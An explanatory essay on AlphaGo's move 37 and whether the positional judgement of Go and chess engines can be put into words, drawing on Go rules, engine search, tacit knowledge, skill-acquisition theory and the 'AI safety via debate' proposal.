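# Explaining positional judgement in Go and chess, and how long people take to understand an AI's move

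## Move 37 and the question it raised

Positional judgement, in board games such as Go and chess, is an estimate of which side a whole position favours, without working out every continuation. Strong players rely on it when a position is too open or too quiet to calculate, which in Go is much of the game. Go and chess programs, called engines, now evaluate positions better than any human, and they regularly play moves whose merit nobody at the board can see. Players then want to know why the move is good, but people still disagree about whether such a judgement has reasons that someone can put into words, and how long a person needs to understand them.

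The usual example is a move by AlphaGo, an engine built by the Google-owned company DeepMind. In Seoul on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played the 37th move of a game against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at a point that almost no professional would have considered. A newcomer needs to know a little about Go to see why the move was odd.

### How a player wins at Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's stone or connected group by filling every empty crossing next to it, which removes it from the board. Capturing helps, but the player with more area wins. Under the Chinese rules used in the Seoul match, a player's area is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones enclose. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White received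 7.5 points in compensation in this match, according to Google's running log of the event, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The half point prevents a tie. Professional games often end before counting because a player who sees no way to win resigns.

Players need fewer stones to enclose ground near the edge of the board, because the edge forms part of the boundary. A corner has two edges, a side has one, and the centre has none. Players therefore tend to start in the corners, spread along the sides and come to the centre last. They number the lines from the edge inward and place most early stones on the third or fourth. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a saying among players that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. Territory is ground that a player has more or less enclosed. Influence is the effect that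 stones have on the area around them, and nobody can measure it exactly.

The third and fourth lines balance each other, as a count of points shows. If White had a complete ring of stones on the third line and Black had one on the fourth, White would enclose the 136 points on the two lines along the edge and Black would enclose an 11-by-11 centre of 121 points, which is close to an even trade. If both rings moved one line inward, White would enclose 192 points and Black only 81. No real game looks like this, but the count explains why players have long been reluctant to push an opponent along the fourth line by playing on the fifth. The opponent gains too much territory along the edge.

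A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The defender gets some low territory, and the attacker gets influence over the middle. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account written for players, a shoulder hit on the fifth line is a problem because it seems to give away territory instead of limiting it.

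These rules of thumb have exceptions. Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which players generally dislike, for only four points of territory, because those stones kept White's apart. AlphaGo went on to gain a winning advantage.

Exceptions like that one are hard to assess because they depend on positional judgement rather than reading. Reading, which chess players call calculation, means working out a specific sequence of moves and replies in one's head. Anyone who doubts a player's claim that a group is dead can ask for the variation, the concrete line of moves that kills it, and see whether the group escapes. Positional judgement has no such quick test. In another game that Baker and Fan show, White holds three corners while Black has little secure territory but has influence across the whole board. A strong player will have a view about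 who is better off, but any proof lies dozens of moves away. Chess players face the same difficulty when they give up a pawn for freer pieces with no attack yet in sight.

### How an engine of AlphaGo's type chooses a move

A program cannot read out every line of play either. Dean (2026) estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a game of Go has about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, giving a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo instead used two neural networks and a selective search.

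Before any search begins, the policy network gives each legal move a probability, called the raw policy prior, or prior. DeepMind first trained the network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online server, so the prior estimated how likely a strong human was to play that move. Without search, this version won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor the moves that led to wins. After more than a million such games, the improved version beat Pachi 85% of the time.

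The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. To train it, DeepMind had the improved policy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and fitted the network to predict the winner. This is the part of the engine that most resembles a player's positional judgement. It takes the whole board as input and returns a single number without an explanation.

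Search ties the two networks together. From the current position the engine looks down one line of play after another. The policy network suggests which moves deserve a look, and the value network scores the positions they lead to. A cruder, faster policy also plays some of those positions out to the end, as a second opinion. Oddly, Dean notes, AlphaGo took its suggestions from the imitation policy and not from the version that played better. Each new look goes to the move with the highest score under a rule of this form:

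score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is its prior, n is the number of times the search has looked at it, and N is the total number of looks at all moves. Real engines multiply the second term by a constant, which is 1 here. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours. It shrinks as the search looks at the move more often, so the move's score comes to depend on Q.

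Suppose there are only three candidates, with invented numbers, and suppose for simplicity that their average values stay fixed.

| Candidate | Prior | Average value in search | Looks out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a routine extension | 60% | 0.50 | about 990 |
| B, a solid defence | 35% | 0.47 | about 390 |
| C, a strange shoulder hit | 5% | 0.56 | about 8,620 |

Early on, the prior dominates. After 144 looks, the engine might have given 100 to A, 43 to B and 1 to C. The scores are then 0.50 + 0.60 × 12/101 = 0.57 for A, 0.47 + 0.35 × 12/44 = 0.57 for B, and 0.56 + 0.05 × 12/2 = 0.86 for C. The next look goes to C, and so do most of the later ones, because its value stays high. At the end the engine plays the move with the most looks, which is C, although the policy network had given it one chance in twenty. Search can also turn the engine away from a move the network favoured, if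 it finds a strong reply that lowers the move's average value. A move with a very low prior may never get a look.

### The second game in Seoul

Lee, one of the strongest players in the history of Go, had won 18 world titles. He had lost the first game the day before. In the second, AlphaGo played Black and soon departed from usual play. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) listed the departures the same day. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, whereas professionals would have extended along the bottom first. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two others apart, which players normally save for much later.

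With move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line of the right side, at grid point Q11. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit on the fifth line at P10, diagonally below Lee's stone and one line further in.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest grade, 9-dan, was giving the English commentary. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he thought the move had been relayed incorrectly. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who watched live and wrote about the game in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), reports that Redmond thought P7, which would have supported Black's stones in the lower right, was more normal. Regan himself at first thought Move 37 was a beginner's move that let White firm up the entire right side by playing Q10.

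People quickly came to admire the move, well before anyone explained what it was for. According to Google Arts & Culture, a commentator checked his screens for a mistake and then said that this looked like an original move. A day later, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the shoulder hit had really taken him by surprise, and he called AlphaGo's play as a whole "exquisite". He talked about its speed and the pressure it put on Lee, but he mostly discussed move 37 in terms of how unlikely it had been.

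Redmond said that one of AlphaGo's programmers looked into the files and found that move 37 had a probability of about one in ten thousand. Google described this after the match as the chance that a human would play the move, and Dean traces it to the imitation policy. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was for strong human players in 2016, not how good it was. Lee's celebrated move 78 in the fourth game had the same probability. By Redmond's account, AlphaGo's search raised move 37 from barely considered to first choice, though how much the search contributed is disputed.

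Lee took a long time to reply, though accounts differ on how long. Dean, drawing on a 2017 documentary, gives more than 12 minutes, while Regan gives over 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left. Regan's figure is better because it comes from a spectator writing the next day and refers to the clock. Each player started with two hours, so Lee had used about 25 minutes on his first eighteen moves and then spent more than half that long on this one. He was away from his chair for part of that time, so the figure only loosely measures how long he spent thinking.

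Lee answered at P11 to protect his prospects along the top, and left Q10 alone. Black took Q10 at move 63, and White's holdings on the right ended up smaller than they had once looked. For the last quarter of the game, Lee had no main time left and had to move within one-minute periods. According to Google, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, also a ninth-dan professional, thought that mistakes in this phase had cost Lee the game. Lee resigned after move 211, and AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. In the documentary, Lee says he had taken AlphaGo for a machine that calculates probabilities until he saw move 37. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says.

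DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive and says that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. People who followed the game at the time were less sure. Redmond gave Lee a pretty good chance until the middle game, and Regan cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. Hassabis said that AlphaGo's own estimate was confident from the midway point, when, according to the American Go E-Journal, the professionals could not tell who was leading.

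Disagreements of this sort were hard to settle in 2016. People were judging the move with the same skill at which AlphaGo had just proved better, and Regan wondered who, apart from AlphaGo, could check their verdicts. Other engines have since become available. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, a strong and freely available engine, which would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same point. This is good evidence that the move was sound but no evidence that it decided the game, so the word "decisive" seems too strong.

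### What would it take to understand the move?

There are several explanations of move 37. The American Go E-Journal reported that DeepMind published long commentaries on all five games in September 2016. They were by Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, and the ninth-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Kierulf had pointed out on the day of the game that the shoulder hit, along with a stone at move 29, made the premature peep work after all. In Go Magic's more general reading, the stone linked distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks.

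These explanations may all be true, but a phrase like "supported several weak groups" would also fit many other stones near the centre, including some bad ones. Reading it hardly helps a beginner tell whether a fifth-line shoulder hit in another game is good or bad.

In 2025 Caleb Biddulph, who had never played Go, asked an online forum for an explanation of move 37 whose success could in principle be tested. He wanted it to start with the rules, then cover the concepts, some example games and finally the move. Ideally, he would then be able to look at a series of similar-looking boards, identify those where a play like move 37 was a good idea, find where to play it and explain why. He was willing to study for up to eight hours, but hoped an ordinary reader could learn something useful in 30 minutes, and he offered $50, perhaps $100, for a good explanation. He had been using "Move 37" as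 shorthand for an idea from an AI system that no human would have had, and he wanted to know whether people could understand such ideas once someone explained them properly.

He expected that they could, at least in part. He argued that a half-hour video can give a layman a vague and flawed notion of a quantum algorithm, and that understanding generally seems to grow fairly smoothly with effort, even in very hard subjects. He then asked what level of Go skill a person would need to understand the move fully, how long it would take with an expert's explanation, and what would happen if they had to study the game without one.

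David Wu, the main developer of KataGo and a strong amateur player, answered that a "real" explanation would be hard to give because the move comes down to a general feel for which positions one prefers. He contrasted this with a "curiosity-stopping" explanation, which satisfies the listener but doesn't make them any better at judging the next position.

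## The case that positional judgement cannot be put into useful words

Wu begins answering Biddulph by pointing out that there is little to calculate. White has a handful of plausible replies to Black's shoulder hit, and Wu considers the resulting shapes obvious. The move involves no critical tactics. A player could read out the likely variations and still not know whether the move was good.

The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given everything else on the board. Nobody can read that far. Even if each player had only two sensible moves at every turn, fifty moves would give 2^50 lines of play, about a thousand trillion, and a hundred would give about 10^30. Wu expects that engines can't settle the question by brute calculation either.

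His evidence is the raw policy prior, the probability a network gives a move before any search. A recent KataGo network gives this move about 25%, whereas AlphaGo's imitation network gave it one chance in ten thousand. KataGo learned from games against itself and AlphaGo's imitation network from human games, so the gap suggests that the move was strange mainly to people. The gap doesn't show how AlphaGo found the move in 2016. Search had to overcome the low prior then, though that search relied largely on the value network's judgement of positions.

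Wu adds that professionals still occasionally outcalculate the best engines in sharp fights, but that no human outplays them by judging long-term advantages better. Engines are therefore furthest ahead in the kind of judgement where there are the fewest decisive variations to show.

Wu says professionals in 2016 had no feeling that this sort of exchange could be good in this sort of position. If some have it now, he thinks they got it mostly from practice with engines and from playing in the styles that engines made common. An engine's feedback is mostly numbers. KataGo estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning, and an interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* says this made it more useful for study than earlier engines. Seeing that a move loses two points doesn't teach a player why, but after enough such corrections the move may start to look wrong.

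Wu therefore doubts that a written explanation could do the same. He has long experience with engine analysis, but he hasn't compared professionals who studied reasons with those who studied only numbers. He also says that modern engines rate some other moves about as highly as move 37. An explanation would therefore have to show why a move that looked bad is about as good as the normal ones, which depends on many small advantages and drawbacks rather than a large gain.

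### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave this view its general form. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers call knowledge we cannot put into words tacit. His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how and may even have a mistaken theory about it.

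Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements. If she turned her full attention to those movements, she would lose her coordination. He thought recognition works the same way. People pick out a friend's face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they treated the likeness as only one clue among others.

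One experiment that Polanyi cites resembles Wu's account of how professionals learn. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. People soon learned from this feedback to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when the experimenters questioned them.

The experimenters, however, knew which syllables came with a shock and could have listed them. A person's inability to state what they know doesn't prove that nobody can state it. Polanyi agreed that researchers can film a skilled worker, identify some of the movements involved and use the results in training. But he thought that such lists are always incomplete, because the learner must still discover how to combine the parts.

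### From rules to recognition in chess

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, described how a learner reaches the point where they can no longer put their skill into words. Their account appeared in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980). Stuart Dreyfus's later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), illustrates every stage with chess.

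| Stage | What the chess player does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Gives each piece a fixed value and exchanges whenever the sum comes out ahead |
| Advanced beginner | Recognises a weakened king's side from examples and follows maxims such as "attack it" |
| Competent player | Chooses a plan, such as an attack on the king, and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it |
| Proficient player (a master) | Sees at once what the position calls for, then calculates how to do it |
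| Expert (a grandmaster) | Sees the aim and the move together |

Verbal instruction becomes less effective as early as the second stage. A novice can apply the piece values without understanding chess, but "attack a weakened king's side" helps only a player who can already recognise a weakened king's side, which has no precise definition. By the last stage, the player responds to a position as an instance of a familiar type. The brothers cite two estimates of how many types a strong player can distinguish, 50,000 and 100,000.

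Stuart Dreyfus supports the model with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a series of games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that a strong player can find good moves while another task occupies his step-by-step reasoning. But the experiment tested only one player, and Dreyfus reports neither the scores nor how Kaplan did without the adding. It also doesn't rule out that Kaplan could have given reasons for his moves afterwards.

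In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus expect an expert's stated reasons to mislead, because being asked for them makes the expert go back to the rules learned as a beginner, which no longer guide the expert's play. The brothers were writing about engineers who interviewed specialists to turn their knowledge into programs. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of that work, found that specialists would accept a rule he proposed and then add that it stopped being true once you had seen enough cases. He worried that knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases", and the brothers replied that expert knowledge does consist of special cases.

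They also predicted that programs written from experts' rules would be competent at best. Chess programs did overtake people, but they relied heavily on searching far more positions than a person can. AlphaGo's networks learned from millions of games, which is closer to the brothers' account of how people become experts than to the rule-writing they criticised.

The psychologist Gobet (2018) objected that the model leaves no room for experts to search or analyse. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) pointed out that strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, and that a chess player who calculates ahead can judge the imagined position as intuitively as the one on the board. The player still needs positional judgement to assess the position where the calculation stops, much as Wu says of the variations after move 37.

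*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds that experts act without deliberating only when things are going normally. In an unfamiliar position they fall back on rules and conscious comparison, and chess and Go have so many positions that few will exactly match a player's experience. This limits how much the model can explain about move 37. It accounts well for Redmond's first reaction, which was to assume an error and move the stone. But a surprising move also makes an expert stop and deliberate, and a player can report at least some of that deliberation.

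### Rules that strong players do without

Some chess writers have reached similar conclusions from studying games. John Watson discusses sayings such as "a knight on the rim is grim", which warns that a knight attacks fewer squares from the board's edge. In *Chess Strategy in Action*, he argues that even a rule that held 60% or 70% of the time would be a poor way to think about a particular position. He concludes from watching and talking to grandmasters that they rarely think in terms of rules and exceptions. When some of them did, he adds, they dismissed playable positions because they looked bad on general grounds. Go players made a similar mistake about the fifth-line shoulder hit.

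Markos (2026), in *The Winning Academy 44*, accepts that beginners need rules but says that grandmasters learn when the details of a position outweigh them. Other writers reject Watson's view. In *John Watson Book Review (45)*, Watson recalls that the Danish international master Jacob Aagaard wrote to him about a new book that opposed Watson's own "more or less 100%".

Willy Hendriks, a Dutch international master, goes further than Watson. As the title of his book *Move First, Think Later* suggests, he holds that a player sees a promising move first and finds the reasons for it afterwards. A post on the blog of the publisher Quality Chess describes his test of the well-known rule that the best answer to an attack on the side of the board is a push in the centre. He took randomly chosen games in which White advanced the pawn on the g-file two squares, a common start to a side attack. A push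 in the centre made sense in fewer than half of them. Hendriks inferred that the rule was worth little and, because a respected author had called it one of the finest rules, that rules in general were worth little too.

The post's objection is that White also knows the rule, and so tends to advance the pawn only when the centre is secure. This is a fair criticism of using the test to judge the rule, because the sample leaves out games in which White didn't attack for fear of a central push. It matters less to the defender, who faces the attack only when White has chosen to play it. The rule is still a useful reminder for the defender to look at the centre, but it isn't enough to decide whether to push.

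In the forum discussion *On AI vs human thinking*, Mike Novack calls Go players' theories useful but slightly wrong shortcuts, because they give local answers in a game that depends on the whole board. His example is joseki, the standard corner sequences that players regard as fair to both sides. A player could complete a correct joseki in all four corners and still have a hopeless position, because the results don't work together.

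These writers make a good case against general rules, but they don't show that judgements about a particular position can't be explained in words. Someone can give a variation or point to the features that make the usual advice wrong there. Watson himself recommends calculation alongside pattern recognition, and players can write their calculations down.

### What happens when a player has to justify every move

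Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that asking for reasons can do harm, using AlphaGo as his example. Its search is easy to show because it consists of sequences of board positions. Its networks produce something more like a feeling about a position, based on an enormous number of past games. AlphaGo could show part of the basis for a move, but the most important part would be missing. Kulveit thinks people are often in the same situation, with one mental process reaching a conclusion and another supplying justifications.

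He says people can sometimes catch this in themselves when someone refutes their argument and they still hold the conclusion about as firmly as before. For example, a commentator might say that a stone is good because it protects a weak group. If a friend shows that the group was already safe and the commentator still likes the stone just as much, protecting the group probably wasn't the real reason.

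Kulveit then imagines a Go master who must justify every move and play the ones with the best justifications. He expects this master to become much weaker, because moves that feel right but that the master cannot justify in words would be replaced by moves with a neat supporting variation. He expects AlphaGo to weaken in the same way if its programmers moved computing effort from the networks to search.

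He reports no trial with a real master, but one of DeepMind's results makes the idea plausible. AlphaGo's improved policy network usually beat Pachi, a Go program that searches, without doing any search itself, so it produced no variations that could explain its moves. However, a player who plays worse while giving reasons may still play better later. Polanyi thought that taking a skill apart could deepen a person's understanding of it, provided that they put it back together afterwards.

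Showing lines of play doesn't remove Kulveit's worry. A programmer could easily have AlphaGo pick out a few lines that happen to agree with its network's evaluation. These might convince viewers but would give them only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position as it did. Kulveit suggests that people who can't give their reasons should describe the experience behind their judgement, for example by saying that they have played at national level. Listeners can then decide how much to trust the judgement, although they won't be able to make it themselves.

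### Whether the judgement has a shorter form

So far the argument has mostly concerned what players can say about their own judgement. An outside observer might still find the reasons, just as the experimenters could have listed the syllables. To rule that out, proponents must also claim that the judgement itself has no short description.

That claim came up in 2021, when Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, challenged readers of an online forum to know everything that the best Go engine knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could say how the engine would respond to an opponent who copied its moves, without trying it out. They could also write a new program that played just like the engine without copying its numbers. Several readers disputed what it would mean to "know" all this, and one argued that the task was probably impossible. Much of the engine's knowledge, this reader suggested,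 might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board:

value = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + w20,000 × x20,000

Each x measures one feature of the position, and each w is the weight training has given it. The weights are the ones that best predict who wins, and there may be no shorter rule that produces them. Another comment in the discussion gave a clearer example, chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. A person can understand the program that built the tables and still find no general reason why one position is a win and a similar one a draw.

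The spread of the contributions determines whether such a sum has a useful summary. Suppose an explanation names the five largest contributions and, for simplicity, that all contributions favour the same side.

| Size of the contributions | Share covered by the five largest | Number needed to cover about 97% |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.025% | about 19,400 |
| Each 0.1% smaller than the one before | 0.5% | about 3,500 |
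| Each half as large as the one before | 97% | 5 |

How much a commentary covers by naming five of 20,000 contributions depends on how unequal the contributions are. If they are all equal, the five make up 0.025% of the total. If each is half the size of the one before, the first five make up about 97%.

In a real position some features favour Black and others White, which makes a partial list riskier. Five true statements in a commentary could add up to a three-point advantage for Black even though White is a point ahead, because the thousands of unmentioned features give White four.

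Words could also do better than the table suggests. If thousands of features tend to rise and fall together, one word such as "influence" might cover them all. And an explanation of why one move is better than another needs to address only the features that differ between the two resulting positions, which may be few.

The figure of 20,000 was an illustration, not a measurement. An engine's network also computes its features in many layers, so a single feature could take a long time to describe. People can find out which case is closest to the truth for Go or chess only by examining real engines.

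Even if the answer is close to the first row, people could still learn the judgement. Wu places engines and people on one continuum, since a top professional also finds moves by intuition that most strong amateurs would never consider. According to Polanyi, a teacher's words and examples always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by discovering something the teacher couldn't say. On this view, an essay on move 37 would help Biddulph little. He would need to practise on many positions, with an engine's evaluation of each, until a fifth-line shoulder hit looked right or wrong to him before he could say why.

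## The case that words and variations can explain it

People who think a positional judgement can be explained need only believe that a good explanation makes a learner a little better at judging new positions, and that more explanation helps further. They don't have to believe that an essay could turn a beginner into a professional. Biddulph relied on this idea when he said that understanding tends to rise smoothly with effort. He was willing to start with simplified material, such as boards with notes on which area is important to control. He would also have accepted a search tree as an explanation of move 37, as long as it was small enough for AlphaGo to have explored it during the game.

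Biddulph's evidence came mostly from other AI systems. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, gave a lot of early gold and experience to supporting characters, who usually have the lowest priority for both. Anyone who knows the game can understand that from one sentence. Biddulph thought most strategies found by AI systems were like this, and he saw move 37 as the closest thing to an exception. But his sample favours his conclusion, because reporters mostly pass on strategies they can describe. For AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, he found only a professional's remark that its play was "unimaginably unusual".

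Go and chess provide a better test, because a learner can dispute an engine's move on the board.

### Arguing with an engine

Watson and Hendriks were criticising general rules. A variation is a claim about one position, so anyone who doubts it can try a different reply and see what happens. One amateur dan player who studies this way says that an engine's recommended move isn't much use by itself, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can make another move best. The player finds it more useful to think of a reply that seems to refute the move and, when the engine's main line has the opponent playing something else, to enter that reply and find out why.

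The exchange below uses an invented position that a reader can check with pencil and paper. Players name each crossing by a column letter, running from A to T left to right and skipping I, and a row number counted from the bottom. In the lower left, Black has stones at C3 and D3, and White has stones at D4, D5 and E3. The engine recommends E4 for Black, which cuts White's stone at E3 off from the other two. In the engine's main line, White then plays F3 to strengthen that stone.

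The learner objects that the black stone at E4 has only two empty crossings next to it, E5 and F4, so White could surely play F4 and capture it on the next turn. The learner enters F4 for White, and the engine plays E5 for Black. The two black stones again have two empty crossings next to them, E6 and F5. White plays E6 and Black extends to F5. White plays G5 and Black extends to F6.

Players call this pattern a ladder, because the stones climb the board in steps. The side that runs usually loses its chain, which eventually reaches the edge and can't extend any further. Here the chain climbs through G7, K10 and N13. On the 44th move of the sequence, Black plays Q15, which connects the chain to a black stone already at Q16. The chain now has three empty neighbours, so White can no longer threaten to capture it with each move. White has played 22 stones in the chase, and Black can attack many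 of them two at a time.

The learner has now found the stone that determines whether the ladder works. They can check this by moving the stone and trying the ladder again, leaving the rest of the board unchanged.

| Black's stone outside the lower left | Result if White starts the ladder |
|---|---|
| Q16, in the upper right | Black connects to it on move 44 and escapes |
| None | White captures the chain in the upper right corner |
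| R10, on the right side | White captures the chain in the upper right corner |

After three attempts, the learner can judge boards they have never seen. The cutting stone escapes if the first stone on the ladder's path is black, and White captures it if that stone is white or the path is empty. The recommendation to play E4 would not have taught them this by itself.

The amateur dan player adds that the method works only for someone strong enough to judge most of the engine's answers. In the ladder, that means knowing when a chain is safe. Professionals can do much more with it. In his online broadcasts analysing AlphaGo's games, Michael Redmond, who moved AlphaGo's stone on his demonstration board in 2016, now goes deep into variations and relates them to similar positions he has met. The amateur doesn't think this conflicts with learning by pattern recognition, because the variations show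 the player which patterns to look for, and the player may still learn to recognise them mainly through practice.

The method gives a less tidy answer for move 37. Ken Regan, while watching, had the natural objection that White can play Q10 and secure the right side. According to a commenter who answered Biddulph, KataGo rates Lee's actual reply, P11, as the best. A learner who enters Q10 instead will see a solid white position on the right, some black influence facing the centre, and a slightly different score estimate, but no collapse of White's stones.

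The learner could still test whether stones elsewhere on the board matter by removing them. Suppose KataGo rated the shoulder hit 0.3 points better than the best alternative, but 0.8 points worse once the learner had removed a certain black stone in the lower left. That stone would be one of the reasons for the move, and a commentator could put it into words. But several stones might pass this test, or a pair of stones might matter only together. The learner would then have a list of partial reasons, which explains more than "it supported several weak groups" but much less than the rule about ladders.

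### Following one line instead of the whole tree

Such an exchange covers a tiny part of what could happen on the board, so it is not obvious why it should convince anyone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed an answer in *AI safety via debate*, while looking for ways people could check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In their proposal, two copies of a system argue against each other, and a human judge decides which has given the most true and useful information.

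In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument on which each side thinks it can win, not every advantage of both places. The debate stops when one side has no answer left rather than when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have been sure of Bali before hearing about the passport.

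A claim about a Go move has the same form. The claim that a move wins for Black means:

for every White reply, there is a Black answer such that, for every next White reply, there is a Black answer such that … Black has more area at the end

The claim covers far too many lines for anyone to check. In a debate, one copy of the engine chooses Black's answers and another chooses White's replies, so the judge sees a single line of a hundred moves. If both copies always choose the best move, the winner of that line is the same as the winner found by searching the whole tree. The judge can count the score at the end, even as a novice who couldn't have found any of the moves.

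Irving and colleagues also state this as a theorem. If the debaters are perfect, a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of checking can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, since neither people nor engines are perfect.

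"AI safety via debate" takes as its central assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and says that only experiments can show where this holds. In a first test, two programs competed to influence an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The assumption clearly holds for the ladder, where 44 moves that anyone can follow refute the claim that White captures the cutting stone.

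It is much harder to apply to a judgement that takes 100 moves to prove right or wrong. Strong engines make small mistakes, so a single game between them is weak evidence about one early move. Suppose that move 37 raised Black's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. By a standard calculation, someone would need to play out about 9,800 games from each position to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wu says that modern engines rate some other moves about as highly, so the real difference may be smaller still. If two moves are equally good, neither side of the debate has a false claim to refute.

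A learner also wants to know more than the result. Someone who watches Black win by two points after a hundred moves still doesn't know which moves mattered. They can go back and question any move, but each question starts a new line with its own doubtful moves. A strong player needs fewer of these lines, because they can stop as soon as they trust their own judgement of the position. The case for explanation by debate is therefore strongest where a line soon reaches a position that the learner can judge unaided. From move 37, in the middle of the board, such a position may be many moves away.

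### Smaller goals than knowing everything

Several people who answered Filan's challenge, to know everything that the best Go engine knows, suggested easier versions of it. A commenter called Nisan didn't believe he could hold all of an engine's knowledge in his head, and imagined a program that could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the engine understood it. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the debate proposal, also suggested a program that could tell people anything the engine knew. He said researchers could instead write out all the engine's knowledge, which would be too long for anyone to read in full, but in a form that let a person understand any part they looked at.

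Christiano thought this version could handle even chess endgame tables without great difficulty, though another reader had offered them as an example of knowledge with no short description. A person could ask about a position and get the answer "a win for White". That answer would be true and exactly what the table contains, but it wouldn't help with the next position. His goal would give people access to an engine's knowledge, which may be enough for checking its conclusions, without teaching them to reach those conclusions themselves.

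A third commenter's version came closer to what Biddulph wanted. For nearly every decision by the engine, there would be a procedure that produced an explanation people could understand, and the explanations would fit into a reasonably consistent framework. Requiring consistency rules out the easiest way of cheating, which is to praise one stone for being close to the opponent and the next for keeping its distance, without explaining when each is right.

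Nisan also asked whether someone could compress an engine's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. He was hopeful because the course could leave out whatever in the network isn't really knowledge about Go, and could use concepts that professionals already have. A professional can learn from the five words "this group has bad shape" what a beginner would need several diagrams to see. The same course would be useless to Biddulph, who had never played. Another reader, Jacob Pfau, similarly expected explanations in general to work best when they fit what a particular learner already knows. He suggested searching an engine's training for the games that led it to prefer its move to a professional's, and showing the professional those games.

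Nobody in the discussion offered such a course, and one Go player, Josh Smith-Brennan, doubted that current engines could support it. He compared them to a teacher who wins every game but doesn't share a language with the pupil, and said he would rather have a weaker teacher he could talk to. The comparison leaves out how much a pupil can learn by playing out replies on the board, as in the ladder, but it is fair for moves whose benefits are spread across the whole game.

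In *Explaining Go* (2023), the philosopher Zack Garrett considers how several leading theories of explanation would apply to an engine's moves. He concludes that Go is harder to explain than other domains, and that an engine is unlikely to satisfy the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's four principles of explainable AI. These require that a system give reasons for its output, that users can understand the reasons, that the reasons match the process behind the output, and that the system operate only within the limits of its reliability.

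The third principle is probably the hardest for an engine to meet. In the ladder, the stone at Q16 is a good reason to play E4, but the engine may not have chosen E4 for that reason, since its policy network might have favoured the cut before any search. A hospital that relies on a program's diagnosis may need to know how the program reached it, but a Go player mostly wants to know why the move is good, and a variation can show that whatever happened inside the engine. Garrett's pessimism therefore applies more to engines that explain themselves than to people who explain engines' moves.

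### Did search or intuition find move 37?

The case for variations is stronger if AlphaGo itself needed them to find move 37. Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2026 that it did. According to 新浪科技's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Graepel thinks the greatest misunderstanding about AlphaGo is that the move was a flash of machine intuition. The policy network gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand, so intuition alone would never have chosen it. Search built a tree with thousands of branches and found that the move led to a better outcome.

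Others have stressed intuition. Soon after the match, Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that the program had captured elements of human intuition and therefore mattered more than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Wu goes further about move 37. He concludes from KataGo's prior of about 25% for the move that it is intuitive for the network too and didn't take deep search to discover.

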